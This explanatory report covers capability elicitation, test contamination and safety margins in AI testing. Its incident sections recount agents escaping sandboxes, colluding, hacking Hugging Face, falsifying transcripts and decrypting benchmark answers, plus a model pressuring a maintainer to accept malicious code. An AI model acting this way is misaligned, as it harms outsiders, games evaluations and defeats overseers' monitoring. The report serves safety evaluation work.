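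Better training in using the models is one possible remedy, and most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM* wanted participants in tests of maximum capability to have some. Both groups should receive it, as they did in the laboratory trial, in case the lessons also teach some biology. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. OpenAI likewise found no effect of earlier experience with language models. These comparisons are weak evidence against training, because people who run into trouble may ask for more help, which would make heavy use look less helpful than it is.

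How much training participants should get depends on whom the trial is meant to represent. Untrained participants are reasonable for estimating what a typical novice could do. A safety margin has to allow for determined users, so the best participants may matter more than the average when setting one. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* trial, the median score was zero in both groups, so the points came from a minority of participants. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

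### What newer models might change

The laboratory trial tested models that were current in mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handled poorly written prompts better. This finding weakens the null result as evidence about current models and suggests that newer models depend less on a user's skill. It does not show that novices would now succeed, because they would still have to do the bench work.

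Planning trials continue to find uplift. According to *Section 2*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, average scores in a virology trial ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% with the model working as an agent. The ratio was also about 2.5 for Opus 4, but the tasks differed, so the similarity does not show that progress had stopped. Participants assisted by Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Plans are improving, but this trial cannot show whether people could carry them out.

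Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests provide little information about physical obstacles. More laboratory trials could narrow the disagreement, but developers cannot easily run one before each release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and four new frontier models came out while participants were still working. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run before each release predict what people can do. That schedule works only for models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release.

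## How the UK and US government testers equip the models they test

The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models from competing companies, sometimes before release. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also writes guidance for developers. In the UK institute's published hacking tests, the model works without human help, so how much of its ability the testers see depends on the tools, prompts and computing time they give it.

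### The UK protocol for elicitation experiments

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute's July 2025 summary of its methods, lists ways to raise a model's performance after training. These include giving the model scaffolds and tools such as a command line or internet access, prompting it to plan or to break a task into parts, having several copies criticise one another's work, and generating several answers and keeping the best.

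The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute would. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic uses to illustrate a normal pace, this equals roughly 9 to 16 months of progress. Testers who skip these techniques could therefore underestimate a model by too much for a fourfold compute margin to cover.

The summary gives the principles of the protocol. Some of the numbers come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten members that includes the UK and the US. It refers readers to the UK protocol for more detail. Together, the two documents describe this procedure:

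1. Testers decide what they want to compare and measure how the model performs with a fixed starting setup. This baseline is the reference point for every later gain.
2. They divide the tasks into three groups that do not overlap: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large set of tasks needs a smaller share for tuning.
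3. They study the model's work on the exploratory tasks, fix glaring failures and run a small pilot to check that the experiment works.
4. They vary the prompt, tools, scaffold or settings on the tuning tasks. For each change, they record what they did, why, and how the score moved. Changing one thing at a time shows which change produced a gain.
5. They run the chosen setup on the evaluation tasks, which they have not looked at while tuning.
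6. They report the changes that helped and those that did not, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

The International Network considers tuning and reporting on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. In an invented example, a tester divides 100 tasks into 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for evaluation, then tries 20 prompts that would each solve half of such tasks in the long run. If the scores vary independently, the standard error on the 72 tuning tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 72), or about 6 points, and the best of the 20 prompts will on average score about 11 points too high. That gain would come entirely from luck, and the same prompt would score about 50% on the evaluation tasks. Reporting the tuning score could mislead a developer who uses the gain to judge how much more users might get out of the model.

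The disadvantage of holding tasks back is that the final result depends on only a few tasks. Suppose the baseline solves 10 of the 24 evaluation tasks and an improved setup solves 15, gaining six tasks and losing one, for a net gain of 21 points. If the two setups were equally good, the seven tasks with different outcomes would still split at least this unevenly, in either direction, one time in eight by chance. Running each task several times reduces this noise, but not the part that comes from having only 24 tasks.

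How far testers should go in equipping a model depends on the attacker they have in mind. The AI Security Institute distinguishes malicious actors by their elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A lone novice may never build a system of cooperating agents, while a well-funded group could. Reporting results from both the baseline and the best setup, rather than only the top score, gives a rough idea of what each kind of attacker might achieve.

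The institute also thinks these experiments could help with forecasting, because what a model can do today with great effort may resemble what later models do easily. If such forecasts prove reliable, the measured gain would help a developer decide how large a safety margin to keep. The institute says it remains interested in this but has not proposed a formula.

### UK test conditions in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models open internet access by default in its cyber tests. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes one such test, in which the institute ran seven models on two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent has to reach a goal, such as a protected piece of data. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked over many steps inside a virtual machine, separated from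 the institute's other systems. The agents could download tools from the internet, as a human attacker would.

The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. The developers allowed this because the institute was a trusted tester. The institute wanted to measure the most the models could do, and it describes both choices as common practice in frontier testing.

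The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It then introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, reconsidered how it designs evaluations, and resumed most testing around the start of October. Testers must now justify internet access for a cyber test. The institute's other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls.

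Tighter controls make it harder to elicit a model's full capabilities. An attacker can visit any site, whereas a model under test can reach only the sites that the testers allow. This will hardly change the result if the testers correctly predict which tools and pages the model needs, but if they leave out an important one, they will underestimate the model, just as they would if they supplied the wrong manual.

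Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so none of the agent's actions reached the real world. The testers again turned off the cyber classifiers. Simulation works well for studying what a model attempts, but less well for measuring how much the web helps, because a simulated web page contains only what the simulating model can write.

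A model may still refuse some requests after testers switch off its classifiers, because classifiers are separate filters and the model itself may have learned to refuse during training. The International Network knows of no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and advises testers to look for them in the records of each run. It also wants testers to state whether safeguards were on and to describe any attempt to get around them.

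The number of attempts changes the meaning of a score. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A developer should use the 65% figure if an attacker can recognise a success and retry easily, but the 10% figure is closer to the real risk if a failed attempt alerts the victim. The International Network therefore asks testers to report how they combine attempts, and suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk.

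Token budgets limit how much text an agent can process and write while it works. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's index of its publications, summarises research in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. The institute has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This frees computing time for difficult tasks, but someone still has to decide how many tokens an agent may use on each attempt.

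The protocol summary's list of techniques does not mention supplied manuals or worked examples. An agent with web access could find public ones itself, but a restricted agent could not. The experiments with invented rules showed that having such material can matter a great deal. Putting a few relevant public documents in the sandbox for a restricted test would restore some of what the model loses without internet access.

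### A worked case: the Zero Energy cyber range

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares it with The Last Ones, an earlier range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in a test reported in April. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

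GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The institute had disabled the cyber safeguards of all three models, and it notes that the results do not reflect how they perform with safeguards engaged, as in public use.

The designers planted no attack route, so the successful models had to find their own, which is better evidence of ability than following a known solution would be. The lack of a planted route also makes an early failure harder to interpret. When only GPT-5.6 Sol had tried the range, its failure could have meant that no practical route existed. The later successes rule out that explanation, but they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

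The range also gave little warning on this measure. A developer that had planned to raise an alert when a model solved Zero Energy in a quarter of its runs would have seen the success rate jump from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The institute was testing GPT-5.6 Sol on other ranges in late July, and by late September it had reported on a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. A useful alert threshold would need a more gradual measure, such as the number of steps completed, or a series of ranges of increasing difficulty. The institute has built such a series since April.

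Two models now solve Zero Energy every time, so testers can no longer use it to rank them or to see how much more they can do. Measuring further gains from new models or better scaffolds will require a harder range.

### What US guidance asks testers to do

NIST's main advice on dangerous capabilities is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (draft, January 2025), which the US center wrote under its earlier name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The guidelines are voluntary and mainly concern developers. They recommend testing a model during training, after training and once it is part of a product, with experts helping to make the tests realistic.

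On elicitation, the draft recommends that testers "maximize model performance" by adjusting prompts, building scaffolds, training the model further or using other means. It also recommends that testers interpret the result in light of any additional effort or resources an attacker could apply. This comes close to recommending a safety margin, but the recommendation doesn't specify the margin's size or how to calculate it.

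The draft has no general rule on internet access. In one of its example tests, a model uses tools and web research to write instructions for a complex task, and an expert grades them. In another, novices write the instructions with a model's help. Testers would choose between the tests according to the threat. An autonomous agent better represents an attack that a model carries out alone, while novices using a model better represent an attack in which the model advises a person.

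To save money, testers can start with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. This works only if the cheap tests can detect the ability being tested. If a model seems safe because it scores low on a closed-book quiz, testers may never run the open-book test that could have revealed the ability.

In tests of safeguards, testers play the part of attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute proposes that the developer compare their skill, resources and time with those of a real attacker. If the testers fall short, the developer can compensate by giving them extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into smaller pieces. When testers attempt a substitute for a dangerous task, the substitute should be at least as easy as the real one.

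The same idea can build a margin into a capability test. For example, the draft describes a test of whether a model can find security flaws in short pieces of code, which should be much easier than finding them in realistic software. A model that fails the easy task probably cannot do the hard one. The difference in difficulty then serves as a safety margin, although nobody can say how large it is in points or months. The margin also depends on experts correctly judging which task is easier for a model, and a model that fails the easy task without tools might manage the harder one with them.

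NIST's newer draft covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer scores automatically. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The practices, also voluntary, cover choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI.

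The International Network built on this draft, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The network wants testers to score every model by the same rules but lets them adapt prompts to each model when they want to find out what it can do. A prompt that suits one model may understate another's ability. Testers should also report reasoning effort, because more effort generally raises performance.

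The network recommends switching off internet access where it is not essential, since models may look up the answers. This advice suits tests of a model's knowledge better than it suits simulated attacks, because real attackers can use the web.

### How access and time limit the tests

The UK and US governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together. According to the AI Security Institute, their testers published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both models are now far behind the frontier, and the tests matter mainly as the start of this joint work. In July 2026, the two governments' testers jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber ability.

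For closed models, the quality of a government test depends on what the developer provides. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute said Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The Institute worked with the US center on these tests. Public access alone would not have shown the testers how the safeguards worked.

A developer can also decline to give testers access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports on 25 September 2026 that the UK institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Three days later, the institute published its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had not withheld every new model. Access can evidently vary between releases, and the institute cannot count on testing each model under the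 same conditions.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Testers cannot spend all of that time on elicitation, because they first have to connect the model to their tools and check that it works properly. The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a badly configured service can make a model look weaker than it is. If an unreleased model has no published scores, the testers have to rely on whatever the developer shares privately.

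Halving the access period cuts the time for elicitation by more than half, because setup, the final runs and the report still take as long as before. In a hypothetical schedule, setup takes 5 days, the final runs and report take 7, and each round of running agents, reading their records and improving the scaffold takes 3. Testers would have time for six rounds in a 30-day window but only one in a 15-day window.

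More computers would let testers do more runs at once, but they would still need the results of one round to plan the next. Reusing scaffolds built for earlier models saves some time, which is one benefit of the UK institute's practice of recording both failed and successful experiments. But a new model may respond best to a different setup. Further training takes longer and requires access that a developer may not grant.

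Some tests, such as the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, cannot fit into the window. A typical bottleneck assessment fits, but at the slower end of the Frontier Model Forum's estimate, testers have time for only two in a row. The version under test may also change before release. The UK institute ran its alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and any later training could alter the results.

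Testers can continue after release, when they have as much time as users do. This helps most with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because testers don't need an agreement with the developer. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. But findings made after release are least useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights.

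Governments also have information that a company could not get by testing for longer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that government agencies hold sensitive information about attackers and past incidents. They may know at which step of a weapons project novices usually fail, and could choose documents and tasks that test that step. A month with well-chosen tasks could reveal more than a much longer search by testers who don't know what to look for.

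### Who sets the safety margin

Neither the UK protocol summary nor the US recommendations on testing set a numerical safety margin. The International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to match safeguards to the abilities they expect a model to have, given their own tolerance for risk, and to explain why those safeguards are adequate. Developers therefore have to choose the size of any margin themselves.

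There is a reasonable case for not setting a number, because the right allowance depends on whether the developer can monitor the model or anyone can download it, and on whether the risk is hacking or biology. A single figure would also go out of date quickly as elicitation improves. But without any figure, two companies could receive the same government result and keep very different margins, and an outsider would have no official standard for judging whether either margin is too small.

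The testers could narrow this gap without setting a universal margin. For each evaluation, they could publish the baseline score, the best score and the effort it took to get from one to the other. If three weeks of work raised a model's score from 30% to 45%, a developer would have reason to allow for further gains by users with more time. If the score had stopped rising after the first week, the developer could more easily justify a smaller allowance, at least for attackers using similar methods.

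## Web access that spoiled tests or caused harm

A live web connection gives a model under test much of the information an attacker would have. It can also let the model find the test's published answers or reach other people's computers. Testers encountered both problems in 2025 and 2026, and the second led the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI to tighten their controls.

### Answers found online

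An agent that searches for the wording of a question may find a page that reproduces the test. Han and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, using the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). For about 3% of the questions, agents found the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. When the researchers blocked the platform, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, a figure NIST also cites. That lowers the score on a whole benchmark by half a percentage point at most.

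A web page can help an agent without containing the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. At the lowest level, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's number, which can shift the agent's attention from the subject to the test. At the middle level, a page supplies context from the question that narrows the search. At the highest level, a page contains both the question and the answer, which the agent can simply copy. A check for copied answers would catch only the highest level.

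When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used a solution it had found online and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model found a published walkthrough and submitted the flag, the piece of data that proves a break-in. The other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1, did not use solutions found online. Three copied answers could add 7.5 percentage points to a score in a single pass through the 40 tasks, but the center repeated the tasks a varying number of times, so the effect on GPT-5's score may have been smaller.

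Blocking web access does not always remove a test's answers. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in open-source software that its programmers have already fixed. According to NIST, users of the benchmark found agents searching a project's stored version history for information about later versions.

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. The benchmark's makers had encrypted the answers, but the key was in publicly available code. The Decoder reports that the model came to suspect it was being tested, went through known benchmarks until it identified this one, and found the key. Its web tool could not read the answer file, so the model found another copy and decrypted all the answers.

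The leaks had little effect on the overall score. In a setup with several cooperating agents, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that came from leaked test material, including two that the model got by decrypting the test's answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model still got 8 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to 85.94% and understated what the model could do. Re-running the questions is the better correction when feasible.

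### How much copying distorts a result

If a model copies the answers to a share *c* of the questions, and could have solved a fraction *p* of those without copying, then copying raises its score by *c*(1 − *p*). In the BrowseComp case, *c* was 11/1,266 and *p* was 8/11, so copying added 0.24 percentage points. The effect was small because the test was large and the model could have answered most of those 11 questions anyway. A hacking test may have only a few dozen tasks, most of them too hard for the model, and then nearly every copied answer would overstate the model's ability.

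A test score earned by copying an online walkthrough overstates what a model could do for an attacker, because a real victim's network has no walkthrough online. Even an answer that wasn't copied may be weaker evidence of search ability than it seems. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the question of whether search agents search or only verify what they already know.

An inflated score can make a developer act too early, which may be a less serious safety error than acting too late. But if the inflated score belongs to an older model already judged safe, it hides some of a new model's improvement when the developer compares the two. In an invented example, the older model scored 50%, including 8 points from copied answers, and the new one scores 52% with the leaks blocked. The new model seems 2 points better, but the real improvement is 10 points.

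Removing the web has the opposite effect, because it blocks both the answers and legitimate research, such as reading about a newly found flaw. In the Humanity's Last Exam runs described earlier, an offline test would have missed whatever part of Claude Mythos Preview's gain came from searching.

Testers can leave web access on and check the record of each run for copied answers. Reading every record by hand takes too long, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour, so it encourages testers to use AI tools for the review. Testers also need to decide what counts as cheating. NIST does not limit it to breaking the written rules. The AI Security Institute counts any out-of-scope action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit, and its use of the term does not necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive. These definitions suit measurement because a copied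 answer distorts the score regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

Review becomes more important as models improve. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Copying may therefore be most common in the models closest to a capability threshold.

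### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on several models, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. In each of the 898 tasks, the agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant the agents to work separately and offline, except that they could install software through an internal service. The agents got around both restrictions, exchanging messages and reaching the internet. They broke into Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

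METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week of the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

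The attack began as an attempt to cheat on the test. According to Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), agents had worked out a general way to produce the flags within four hours. But they had read about the benchmark online and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got the flags, so the attack did not improve their results.

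Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some tasks in which the specified flaw could not be used to exploit the software. Impossible tasks cannot measure a model's hacking ability, and here they gave persistent agents a reason to look for another way to score.

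The incident also undermined two assumptions that testers commonly make. When they calculate the chance of success over several attempts, they usually assume that the attempts are independent, but these agents shared their discoveries. Testers also rely on each run's records to detect cheating, but METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its figures are estimates because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

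OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how serious the problem was. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it was not using on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

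OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the changes. The company separated its test environments more strictly, so that one compromised service should no longer give access to the internet. It also paused some training for two weeks. Monitoring now covers every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools, and uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the run.

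Part of the danger came from trying to measure the models' full ability. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But an attacker who has the model's weights can leave those protections out, so testers still have to run models without them, and need strong outside controls when they do.

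### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The agents in the UK test already had internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The tenth such run involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute counted 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and traced most of these to a single sustained effort by one agent.

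That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. It acknowledges that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented a worse outcome.

The AI Security Institute's setup contributed to the agent's behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The instructions also did not forbid it to target people. But the institute notes that the agent behaved the same way in other runs even though it had what it needed for the intended solution. The activity started on 25 July. The institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour.

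The agent may have thought that the people were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by repeating the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. Testers therefore cannot count on a model to hold back when it recognises that a target is real.

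Besides the internet controls and live monitoring, the AI Security Institute added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and began auditing its past tests for similar behaviour.

Anthropic had reported incidents of its own a few days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times. A later review of its records found a fourth case. In each case, an outside company had built the test, and the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

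### Legal consequences

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's own account could help both sides. The sighting in May and the lack of monitoring support the state's claim, but OpenAI can point out that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about.

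A criminal case might be harder to bring. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins notes that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear, and that the offence requires knowingly breaking into a system. OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A claim about foreseeable harm could avoid this difficulty, because it concerns the precautions the company should have taken.

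The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such testing because the Act exempts research.

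The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In its July 2026 disclosure, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it described as "pre-release". The exclusion seems to fit the pre-release model better, because it may not cover tests of GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the European market.

The exclusion also does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents acted on real systems, but the company had meant to keep them offline, and the Act's definition concerns tests that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation. If the exclusion is read broadly, the Act would barely cover some of the riskiest work on new models, while a narrow reading could push companies towards restricted tests, which are safer but more likely to miss a model's capabilities.

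### Five ways to provide the web

Testers can choose among several designs between full internet access and none. The table compares five of them.

| Design | What it measures | What it misses | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Performance with nearly everything an attacker can reach | A fair comparison over time, because pages change | Copied answers and harm to outsiders |
| Live web with blocked sites | Performance without the known leaks | Useful material on the blocked sites | Copies of the answers elsewhere, and harm through sites that remain open |
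| Stored copy of the web | Searching and reading, under the same conditions for every model | Newer pages, online services and new downloads | Answers saved along with the other pages |
| Fixed document set | Use of the material that testers selected | Finding the material, and anything the testers left out | An unlucky selection, or one that gives away the answer |
| Simulated network | Carrying out an attack over many steps | The variety of real systems and people | A forgotten connection to the real internet |

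Blocking sites is the easiest way to correct a live test, and it may be enough for questions with short answers. But testers can block only the leaks they know about, and Claude Opus 4.6 found a second copy of the BrowseComp answers when it couldn't read the first. Blocking an entire platform such as Hugging Face also removes datasets that a model might legitimately use. Blocking does even less to protect outsiders, because an agent can misuse any site that accepts messages or files. Allowing only approved sites is safer but excludes a larger number of useful pages.

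With a stored copy of the web, testers can search for the test's questions beforehand and delete the pages that contain them. Two models tested months apart will also see the same pages, so a difference in their scores does not come from changes in the web. However, the copy goes out of date, and testers who update it have to rerun the older models to keep the comparison fair. A fixed document set is easier to check, since experts can read every page. Testers can use it to learn whether a particular manual supplies a missing step, but not whether an attacker would have found that manual.

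In tests of biological or chemical knowledge, a model mainly needs to read, so giving it a stored copy of the web removes much of the risk and takes little away from the test. A hacking test also needs systems to attack. Testers could combine the stored copy with a simulated network and install the tools the agents are likely to need in advance, so the agents don't need an outside service to fetch software. This would also have removed the internal service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

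OpenAI's agents and the Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents all reached the internet from tests that their developers believed were offline. An accidental connection can be more dangerous than a deliberate one if the model is told that everything is simulated, because it then has a reason to treat real systems as targets. Testers can check for a connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each test and monitoring outgoing traffic during it.

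No single precaution prevents every leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies leaks by the countermeasure they defeat. For example, a private test set keeps a model from finding published answers, but not from finding answers in a project's version history. Testers who restrict web access can estimate how much the restriction lowers scores by running a small share of the tasks on the live web, with close monitoring and no targets outside the test. Suppose a model solves 40% of those tasks with a stored copy of the web and 46% on the live web after the testers have removed copied answers. The testers would then have grounds for adding about six points to their safety margin, though with only a few dozen tasks, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

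## Anthropic: from a sixfold compute buffer to case-by-case judgement

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a safety margin of a sixfold gap in effective compute between the test result that would trigger action and the level of ability it considered dangerous. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. Since February 2026, its policy has also had no fixed testing interval, and the company decides case by case whether the evidence for safety is strong enough.

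### The sixfold buffer of 2023

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever the safeguards a model needed were not ready.

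Training continues between tests, so a model could cross the ASL-3 threshold before the next one. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early. People discussing the policy often call the test result that triggers action (the alert threshold) the yellow line, and the dangerous level of ability (the capability threshold) the red line.

Anthropic aimed to have the red line at six times the effective compute of the yellow line, and to test again after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model scores just below the yellow line and its effective compute grows almost fourfold before the next test. The red line is then only about 1.5 times (6/4) the model's effective compute.

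Compute factors multiply, so the sum for test points becomes a product. If *g* is the growth between tests, *e* the shortfall in elicitation and *u* the later gains by users, the margin holds as long as

*g* × *e* × *u* < 6.

With *g* = 4, the product of *e* and *u* has to stay below 1.5. A 1.2-fold shortfall and 1.3-fold later gains would multiply to 1.56, and the model could cross the red line before the next test. Most models would have more room. A model at half the yellow line at its last test would be at twice the yellow line by the next, leaving a threefold gap to the red line.

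Anthropic intended the remaining 1.5-fold, by which the buffer exceeded the testing interval, to let training continue while the tests ran. A training run on fixed hardware that took 60 days to reach a test would grow 1.5-fold in another 30 days, so a month of testing could use up the whole remainder.

Anthropic planned to repeat the tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, rather than reserve part of the sixfold buffer for techniques that users might discover later. For a model that Anthropic still controlled, *u* then had to cover only about three months of progress. The quarterly tests would not protect against later improvements if someone stole the weights. Anthropic thought that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer to allow for techniques discovered later.

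### What the 2023 tests assumed

Anthropic included known elicitation techniques in the threshold. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous immediately, or after further work for less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $200 million to train, that would allow less than $2 million of fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals within the same budget, so refusals did not count as evidence of safety.

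If testers followed the policy, *e* would therefore be close to 1, and the buffer would have to cover only growth and undiscovered techniques. It was too small to also make up for tests that left out techniques worth 5 to 20 times as much compute, the range the UK's AI Security Institute cites.

The policy's most detailed test conditions were for autonomous abilities. The model worked at a command line on a computer with live internet access. Each attempt could cost about $1,000, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time, and testers were supposed to raise the budget to allow for known improvements they had not yet implemented. They also had to train the model on similar tasks and read its transcripts for failures that a better scaffold might fix. They gave the model only the task prompt, with no manuals or worked examples, but the test was still open-book because the model could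 use the web.

A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks triggered the alert. Anthropic listed five example tasks, so a model needed to pass three. A model with a 10% success rate on each try would pass a given task 65% of the time. If the results were independent, it would trigger the alert in about 77% of tests, and a model with a 5% success rate would trigger it in about 32%. Anthropic made the rule strict because it expected that developers could easily make an occasional success much more reliable.

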